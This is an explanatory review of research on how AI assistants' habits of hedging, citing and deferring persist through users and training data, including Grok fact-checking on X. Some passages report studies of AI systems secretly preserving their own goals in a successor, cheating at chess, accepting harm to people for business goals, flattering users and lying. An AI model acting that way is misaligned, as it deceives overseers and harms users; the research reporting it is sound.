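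The hedges seem to have prompted people to check the AI's answers. They were random, so they could not have shown readers which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People with no AI reported searching for 93% of the questions and had the highest accuracy. But this AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra doubt was useful. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

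Hedges can also help people tell good answers from bad ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people judged whether an AI partner had placed a puzzle piece correctly. They accepted 78% of wrong moves when the AI's messages were generic, 57% when the messages described the move and 36% when they hedged. People also got better at telling right moves from wrong ones, rather than just rejecting more of both. In an exploratory version where the AI hedged when the model's own uncertainty crossed a threshold, participants still accepted 50% of wrong moves.

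### Matching hedges to what the model knows

A model's internal probabilities often contain information about its reliability that its wording leaves out. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely answers from three models were to be right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' usual explanations gave the right answer the higher estimate only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

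The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". To simulate a well-calibrated assistant, they analyzed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates became noticeably more accurate, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not. They could tell which answers to doubt without knowing which to choose instead. Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, which may be why hedges improved their answers.

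These models are now old, but calibration is still a problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models, found that newer models are not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Matching hedges to a model's stated confidence would therefore help least on hard questions, which probably include many of the disputed ones.

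Showing uncertainty about parts of an answer can also reduce trust in the whole answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults AI search answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Highlighting the passages the AI was unsure about reduced people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Both still fell, but by less, when the display also highlighted passages the AI was confident about.

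However, the effect depends on how the uncertainty is shown. In an exploratory analysis, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty in the whole output, in individual tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and in the relations between parts of the answer. Confidence in the AI was 3.52 out of 5 when the relations were marked and 3.24 when no uncertainty was shown. People also became slightly less confident in themselves. Developers may therefore be able to show uncertainty without losing users' trust, although higher trust is an improvement only if the AI deserves it.

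### How training could remove hedges

If the people who rate answers dislike hedging, training could make models hedge less. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined public datasets in which people had chosen between two texts. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. When one text was hedged and the other was plain, people chose the hedged text 9% less often. They seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked certainty, since they did not prefer emphatic wording like "I'm certain" to plain statements.

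The difference is small, and hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. But training can amplify a small preference. Zhou and colleagues also tested an open-source *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices and then scores answers while another model trains. They varied the opening phrases of answers about capital cities. Answers with plain openings averaged 4.03, those with emphatic openings 0.82 and those with hedged openings −1.86. In the GPT and LLaMA-2 families, models trained on human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while earlier versions did the opposite. These models date from 2023 or before, and developers may have corrected for the bias since.

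When a model leaves out its uncertainty, most readers will take its answer as certain. In another of their experiments, 25 people read only the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic openings. They relied on answers with hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

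Users give developers little reason to restore expressions of doubt. First-person hedges made Kim and colleagues' participants less keen to use the system, while impersonal hedges did not, so a developer worried about losing customers might choose impersonal hedges even though they did less for accuracy. Users don't seem to reward refusals either. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that an AI's occasional refusals did not make people see its definite answers as more confident. Benchmarks that reward guessing add to the pressure against expressing doubt. The plain, confident answer is therefore the default most likely to persist from one model to the next unless developers deliberately train against it.

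### Citations and the readers who rarely check them

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

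Some of the links were relevant, but others came at random from earlier participants' questions. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but by 0.27 points less when they were random. The remaining gain of about 0.13 is hard to distinguish from zero, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. The paper's claim that even random citations raise trust is therefore less well supported than its claim about citations in general.

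Li and Aral's much larger experiment provides better evidence that bad citations raise trust. Invented or broken references raised it about as much as valid ones did. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' result if people noticed that the random links in that study were off-topic, since an invented reference can look relevant until someone tries to open it. In Li and Aral's experiment, references significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs, but not in answers about vaccines, climate change or four other subjects.

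People also vote for answers with more links. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who had asked two anonymous assistants the same question and picked the better answer. In a sample of about 800 conversations, they checked whether the cited pages supported the claims and estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, where 0 means no association. Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in either kind corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in ways the analysis missed.

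Answers that cited social media, community blogs or technology sites also did slightly better in the votes, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's articles are often too broad for the question or updated too slowly to cover recent news. If developers trained on these votes, their models might add more links without making them more relevant, and rely less on encyclopedias.

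Developers often use other models instead of people as judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared people's preferences in scientific question answering with those of four open models. Citations influenced the models' choices differently from people's, and the four models differed from one another. A developer's choice of judge could therefore affect how its assistant cites sources by default, even if nobody intended to set a citation policy.

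How often people check citations depends on the setting. In ordinary searches, people rarely click the sources in Google's AI summaries. Ding and colleagues' participants checked citations for 9.8% of the answers that had them, and a check meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. In Kim and colleagues' medical study, people clicked a link for roughly a third of the answers, probably because their task was to find the right answer. One participant in that study still said they assumed the AI was right if a link's title agreed with it.

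### Whether people change what they ask of other sources

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether an assistant's style changes what people ask of newspapers, doctors or one another. An experiment could have people spend several months using assistants that differ only in style, then show everyone the same unsourced leaflet and record who asks for evidence. The closest experiments measured something else, and most lasted only one session.

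Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence can shift toward an AI's. Their 270 participants used details such as age and occupation to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, 40 alongside an AI that stated its confidence, and another 40 alone. Their confidence moved closer to the AI's average of 80% and stayed closer after the AI was gone, though the lasting shift was fairly small (0.30 standard deviations). The AI was right 80% of the time but the participants only 64%, so 80% confidence was too high for them.

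The lasting shift was not statistically significant among people who were told after each guess whether they were right. Confidence picked up from an AI might therefore last longer on questions where people rarely get feedback, such as how wine affects the heart. But every group worked with the AI at some point, so practice may explain some of the change.

First impressions of an assistant can also last. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI, in groups of 25. In one group, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and then its hedges matched its accuracy perfectly. These players correctly decided whether to rely on it in 86% of the later rounds, compared with 97% for players whose AI had been well calibrated throughout. Players whose AI hedged unnecessarily five times early on did just as well later, at 98%. But in Ding and colleagues'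 experiment, people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less. Both results are about trust in the same assistant, so neither shows what people would demand of a newspaper.

Proma and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in people's choice of sources. After reading the responses, participants chose three people to follow, and those who had a bot chose people with more accurate beliefs. The people they followed had an average error of 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group.

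However, the way the researchers calculated these averages favored the bot group. They left out the most accurate account each participant followed, which was the bot for anyone who followed it and the most accurate human for everyone else. Suppose three people have errors of 1, 2 and 3. A participant without a bot who follows all three has the 1 removed, leaving an average error of 2.5. A participant who follows the bot and two of the three people at random has the bot removed, leaving an error of 2 on average. Some of the reported gap could therefore have arisen even if the bot had no effect on whom people trusted.

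The longest experiment, by Rani and colleagues, followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines and images were real, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items without help. By the fourth week, their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, but their accuracy before talking to the AI had not changed significantly. This suggests that people may have made less effort right after getting help, rather than permanently lost a skill. The sample was small, and each person judged only a few new items per session, so differences in difficulty could also have affected the results. Even a lasting loss of skill would differ from a change of norm, because someone who has become worse at spotting fake news may still insist that a newspaper name its sources.

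## Experiments on models: habits passed on through training data

An assistant's habits could outlast it even if readers never change what they ask of a newspaper or a doctor, because later models learn from text that it wrote or influenced. Forethought listed this transmission first among its four sources of inertia. It can happen through answers that a developer chooses as training data, model-written pages on the open web, descriptions of how AIs behave, and ratings from people influenced by earlier models. Experiments show that style and some broader dispositions pass from model to model. The evidence on hedging is partial, and nobody seems to have tested whether habits of citing or deferring to sources pass on too.

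### Answers that developers choose

Developers commonly fine-tune a new model, the *student*, on answers from another model, the *teacher*. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how much of the teacher's style the student acquires. They trained a program to tell whether an answer came from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and it was right 96.5% of the time. After they fine-tuned the base versions of both models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

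They also ran the test in reverse, fine-tuning one copy of a third model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. The program could tell these two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both tests, style depended much more on the training answers than on the underlying model.

Developers can pass on habits through training data deliberately. In *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), selecting synthetic answers for particular qualities made student models' answers up to 116% longer or up to 40% less toxic.

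Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether training one model on another's answers can pass on a disposition that the answers show no sign of. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One tended to accept a risk of harming people to meet a business goal, and the other tended to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science and technology questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller models on only the correct answers. They then gave the smaller models scenarios in which a business goal conflicted with people's safety.

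IBM's Granite model avoided the harmful option in 52% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28% after learning from the risk-accepting one. Much of this difference came from about 2% of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have continued differently. Leaving those tokens out of training cut the gap from 23 points to less than 10, while leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it. Later training on preferred and rejected answers made students more cautious, but those that had learned from the risk-accepting teacher were still less cautious than those that had learned from the unmodified model.

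The result was less consistent with other teachers. When Tang and Yen used a model from the French company Mistral as the teacher, Granite's students hardly differed. But the Qwen results still show that checking answers for correctness doesn't always keep a teacher's disposition out of its students.

### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of transfer between models that they called *subliminal learning*. They told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers. The copy came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the preference passed between models that shared a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

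The proposed explanation depends on the two models starting with the same internal weights. The change that gives the teacher a preference for owls also slightly alters which numbers it writes. Training the second model to write those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so it picks up some of the preference for owls.

More complicated traits can pass this way too. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student did so on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with male names. The second result is closer to an assistant's defaults, many of which are conditional, like relying on an agency only for medical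 questions. Some of the experiments, including the chess experiment, gave the student the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which hold far more information than ordinary text.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system message used in training, but in only 13% without it. The researchers found the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model, and not when they retrained all the weights.

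*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer with full retraining, in a small research model, Pythia. A shared base mattered a great deal but wasn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open research model.

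Subliminal learning probably matters most when a company builds a new model on the same base as one of its old ones. It is a weak explanation for the spread of habits between companies, where they can pass more easily through ordinary answers.

### Text about how AIs behave

Pretraining data includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to complaints about chatbots. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave as this writing describes. They trained four fairly small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own.

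The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning. The extra documents in the last two rows made up about 1% of the training data. They described scenarios like those in the first set of questions, but Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the second set.

| Text about AI in pretraining | First set of questions | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
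| **Most text about AI removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Extra documents about AIs behaving badly** | 51% | 40% |
| **Extra documents about AIs behaving well** | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. Afterward, on the first set of questions and with a system message encouraging good behavior, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with extra good examples. Even the model pretrained with extra bad examples behaved better after fine-tuning than the one pretrained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned to recognize the behavior that fine-tuning discouraged.

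This is good evidence that pretraining can have effects that survive later training, but the effects don't look hard to change. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the models made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were added throughout. The models were much less capable than the leading ones, and their fine-tuning was simpler than what large developers use. None of the questions was about a factual dispute. Widespread online jokes about chatbots that hedge might teach new models to hedge, but this experiment didn't test that.

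*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, suggests why such text would matter. It proposes that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AIs, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer, so teaching the model one habit can also teach it others.

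Some odd results fit this account. Models trained to write insecure code also started expressing a wish to harm people, as a malicious programmer might. A model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

If the account is right, a model could pick up character along with style. A flat "No, that's a myth" may suit a character who expects people to take his word. Training a model on many such answers might then make it cite less, even if nobody intended that. Marks and colleagues also warn that training an assistant to claim ignorance of something it isn't allowed to reveal may make it more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, training an assistant to say "experts disagree" when they don't could make it less honest in general.

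These are predictions, and Tang and Yen's results count somewhat against them. Their student models' willingness to accept harm in business scenarios rose or fell, but their willingness to help with harmful requests showed no consistent change. Evidently, one part of a character can pass on without the rest. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They attribute many un-humanlike mistakes to the model simulating the Assistant badly, which is plausible but makes the account harder to disprove.

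### Model-written pages and model collapse

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the software's errors. The share rose 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected ones, so a developer who favors well-known sites would collect less of this text.

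That estimate includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited, so it doesn't show that models wrote a quarter of the web. It covers old pages as well as new ones. Visokay and colleagues cite the company Graphite, which found that the AI-generated share of new English-language articles jumped at first and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even if that share stays level, the AI-generated share of the whole web can still rise, because pages from before ChatGPT make up less of it every year. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of American newspapers from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9% of articles.

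Training models on text written by other models may cause *model collapse*, the gradual loss of rarer material that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose 1% of texts about alcohol mention some minority finding. If a model writes 100 texts and mentions the finding at the same rate, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them includes it. In that case, the finding would be missing from the training data of a successor trained only on those texts, and from that of every later model trained the same way.

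*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Position* (2025), a reply to the more alarming claims, distinguishes replacing old data from adding to it. If each generation adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the human share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, but the texts that mention the minority finding are still there. The leading developers can keep human text in their training data because they have already collected large amounts of it.

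*Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of research on the problem, also concludes that keeping human text limits the damage, but it cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both results may hold, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

Model collapse is only partly relevant to whether defaults persist. Keeping human text in the training data preserves facts that a model might otherwise lose, but it doesn't determine how an assistant presents them. A model could have access to every study of moderate drinking and still have learned from its predecessor to answer, "Experts disagree, so talk to your doctor."

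### Ratings from people who use AI

AI can also influence the human ratings that developers use in training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that synthetic text has already entered annotations that researchers bought from online workers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions can sway such workers. Five people labeled each quotation in a set that required subjective judgment. All five agreed on 8% of the quotations without help and on 38% when they saw a model's labels highlighted.

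A developer who saw the second figure might conclude that the labels had become more reliable, when mostly the workers had become more alike. But the workers were labeling quotations, not rating chatbot answers, and nobody trained an assistant on the results, so this is evidence for only the first half of the route.

Human ratings may also contribute less to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, than many researchers think. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before any training on preferences, each model already had at least 85% of its final score on every measure. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

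One of the three measures includes how often a model avoids giving direct guidance, which resembles unhelpful hedging. It also counts emotional reassurance and accepting the user's premises, so it doesn't isolate evasiveness. The average score on this measure rose from 41–53% before the models learned from example answers to 74–84% afterward. The increase still suggests that the choice of example answers, many of which now come from other models, could spread evasive habits more than raters do.

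Other habits do seem to come from ratings. Early chatbots overused words like "delve", and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research that traces this to training on human feedback. The slight dislike of hedges that Zhou and colleagues found among raters could work the same way. Different habits probably enter at different stages of training, so a developer who fixes only one stage may miss some of them.

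### How alike the answers are

If habits spread between companies, their models should sound more and more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and many of the rest compared it to a weaver. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 71% and 82%, where 100% means identical. Jiang and colleagues suspect the cause is shared data or models being trained on one another's output, but they couldn't confirm it.

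*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study made too easy a comparison. The study compared these scores with those of answers to different requests, and two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. The study also didn't measure how much people's answers vary.

Other researchers have since compared models' answers with people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' answers on creativity tests were much more alike than people's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that their answers generally clustered, while people's were more spread out. The similarity among models' answers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

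Models that share stock ideas and phrases may still settle disputes by different standards of proof. Sun and colleagues' program was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five leading chatbots had written an answer, so the chatbots' wording still differs. Lenz's test showed that models' verdicts often differ too.

People have started using some of the phrases too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses abruptly became more common after its release. Another study it cites implies that writers used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

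The abstracts show only that people use ChatGPT. Speech is better evidence that people have absorbed its vocabulary, provided they aren't reading a script it wrote. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore looked for that vocabulary in unscripted podcast conversations. When people use these words without ChatGPT's help, what they say or write can also end up in training data, which completes a feedback loop for vocabulary. But picking up words like "delve" doesn't necessarily change what a person accepts as proof.

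### Hedging, citing and deference

Of the three defaults, hedging has the best evidence of transfer, although the experiments measured numerical confidence rather than confidence expressed in words. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) used a teacher that was 74.5% confident on average but right only 44.7% of the time. A student that learned from the teacher's stated probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. A second student, which learned from better-calibrated estimates extracted from the teacher's internal activity, was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate, so most of the overconfidence was gone. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a student's stated confidence follows the confidence labels it learned from.

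A well-calibrated teacher can also produce an overconfident student when the teacher has evidence that the student lacks, as *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) explains. For example, a teacher may be rightly confident when it answers questions about alcohol with the relevant studies in front of it. A student trained on those answers without the studies learns to sound just as sure. Qualifications could therefore go missing more often, but no experiment has tested whether a phrase like "the evidence is mixed" passes from teacher to student on disputed questions.

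The idea that citing habits transfer between models is an inference from how style transfers. Formatting carries over easily, so links and footnotes probably would too. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the phrases that set Claude apart included "according to" and "based on". A student model could easily copy these phrases without learning to look for a source or check that it supports the claim.

The evidence that source deference can pass through training data is even weaker. Tang and Yen showed that a disposition can pass from teacher models to their students through correct answers on unrelated subjects, and deference is a disposition of sorts. But they studied a disposition to accept harm, and they had trained their teachers specifically to differ on it. Their method could be used to test deference directly. Researchers could train one teacher to treat health agencies' statements as final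 and another to weigh the studies, train a student on each teacher's answers to chemistry questions, and then ask the students about the health effects of wine.

### Removing a habit on purpose

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread through several of the company's models before anyone understood why. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. While training that personality, the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them.

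The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate during training. OpenAI had also reused model-written answers as training examples, and many of those in GPT-5.5's data mentioned goblins or gremlins. This is an unusually well-documented case of the first link, in which a default persists across models, although nobody chose this default.

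To get rid of the habit, OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. A known habit could therefore survive into one more model, but the company could limit it there and try to keep it out of later ones.

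Mentions of goblins were easy to deal with because the investigators could search for the word, which fits Forethought's view that developers can train away visible habits. Excessive deference is much harder to filter out, because quoting a health agency may be right for one question but settle another too soon. A developer would first have to suspect a problem, and would then need people who know the research on each question to tell the two cases apart.

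## Chatbots as public fact-checkers: usage data and surveys

Most conversations with AI assistants are private, so researchers rarely see people use an answer against one another. They can on X, where users have been able to tag xAI's chatbot Grok in a reply to any post since March 2025 and get an answer in the same thread. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months there. Many people now challenge a claim by publicly asking a chatbot about it, but there is little evidence that anyone feels bound by the answer.

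### What people ask and what they get

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million in total. Most of the requests were about politics, economics and current events.

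Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a higher share. They took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges in many languages from Grok's first three months on X and had a model sort them by purpose. The model classified 17.8% as attempts to verify a claim and another 36.6% as requests for information. The two studies covered different periods and languages, and probably defined fact-checking differently.

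Few people see Grok's answers. The median reply in the sample had 44 views and no likes. Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users appeared only once in the sample, and they describe adoption as widespread but shallow. But a sample can't establish that adoption is shallow, because it can miss a user's other questions. If it included one exchange in 50, someone who had asked Grok ten times would usually be missing from it, and if they did appear, there would be about a 91% chance that they appeared only once.

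Grok's default on X was to answer fact-check requests, usually without saying where the answer came from. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and used Claude to classify Grok's replies. Among the 24,439 posts in their main analysis for which they recovered an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Two people who checked 100 replies each agreed with Claude on 74% of them, and nearly all the disagreements were about whether a verdict was mixed. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence.

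Wack and Warren also asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 how often they thought Grok judged the claims it checked to be true. The median guess was between 45% and 54%, a range that includes the actual figure of 51.4% of its true-or-false verdicts. People may have a fairly accurate picture of Grok, but that range was the middle one of seven options, where the median would probably fall if everyone guessed at random. The question didn't cover whether people would accept Grok's verdict or expect others to.

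### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues used 100 posts to compare the bots with professional fact-checkers, and the professionals with one another. Wack and Warren report the results of a September 2026 revision, which used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers.

| Agreement with a fact-checker | February version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok** | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| **Perplexity** | 57.7% | – |
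| **Another fact-checker** | 64.0% | 59.3% |

A bot that agreed with the fact-checkers as often as another professional would have scored about 64% on the first test. Both bots scored significantly lower. In the revision, Grok was only 1.4 points behind, partly because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less. Grok's result is respectable, but on these posts a second professional would have given a different verdict about four times in ten.

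In the February version, the Grok models available to developers through an API did better than the public bot and did not differ significantly from the professionals. OpenAI had objected to Full Fact's use of an API, but testing Grok that way would have made the public bot look better than it was.

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, or about one in seven, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Posts that people bring to both bots may be unusually contentious, though. When Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model recheck a sample of Grok's verdicts, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones. Those figures exclude posts that Perplexity could not resolve and posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict, so some of the disagreement in the earlier study probably came from one bot giving a definite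 verdict when the other did not.

### Answers during breaking news

People often want a fact check before anyone has had time to do one. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X had its busiest day ever on March 2, 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Fake war footage was spreading, and X was paying users based on how much attention their posts got.

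DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, analyzed about 130,000 posts in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) and found that Grok had already given inaccurate and conflicting verifications during the previous year's war. The chatbots in Full Fact's trial made similar mistakes, wrongly saying that pictures and footage came from Iran or Israel.

In the first hours after someone asks Grok about a post, the thread often contains nothing else to compare Grok's answer with. X's other system for checking posts, Community Notes, shows a volunteer's correction under a post only if volunteer raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok typically answered within a minute, while only 3.3% of the posts that people asked about ever showed a note. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. X now has Grok reply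 only to paying subscribers when demand is high.

A slower process doesn't always stop errors from spreading either. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly said an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted.

### Did Grok draw people away from Community Notes?

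If people can get an answer from Grok in a minute, they may stop volunteering to write Community Notes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested this in *From Notes to Bots* (2026). According to Indicator, they used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it, then compared the projection with what happened over the next three months. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings were all significantly lower than projected.

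This comparison can't separate Grok's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The baseline was short and included the start of a new American presidency. If political news had temporarily raised activity, the projection would have been too high, and a return to normal would have looked like an effect of Grok.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) describes two other problems. The share of notes that raters found helpful had been falling since May 2024, which may have discouraged volunteers. In May 2025, within the three months that Zhou and Hou examined, notes briefly disappeared from X, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level.

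Renault and colleagues also saw a large fall in proposed notes after Grok's launch. According to Indicator, they suspect that chatbots are replacing Community Notes but say they cannot show this with their data. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a note request or a helpful note, after adjusting for popularity and other features. This is slight evidence against displacement but doesn't rule it out, because a volunteer who loses interest in Community Notes would stop writing notes on all posts, including those where nobody tagged Grok.

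A control group would help isolate a chatbot's effect. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities where people ask for information with other communities. It found no decline in help-seeking after ChatGPT's launch and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. Earlier research had found a 25% fall on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Because a chatbot's effect can differ so much between communities, neither result is reliable evidence of what happened on X.

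### Notes written by AI

X began letting people submit AI-written notes in July 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that the AI share of all new notes rose from 0.2% in September 2025 to 12.7% in March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X, according to Indicator.

R Street counted about 54,000 to 70,000 notes by human volunteers each month from September to March, with no clear decline. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that most of the AI notes X displayed were on posts where no human had proposed one. So, at least at first, AI mostly added notes that people would not have written.

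R Street also found that AI notes were twice as likely as human ones to appear publicly. But AI writers can only work on posts that enough users have already flagged, while volunteers can write about any post. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, removed much of this difference by comparing 1,614 notes from an AI writer they built with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts. Their AI writer ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026.

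| Share of notes that X displayed | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| **All notes (R Street)** | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| **Notes on posts the AI writer covered (Li and Bakker)** | 13.1% | 18.0% |

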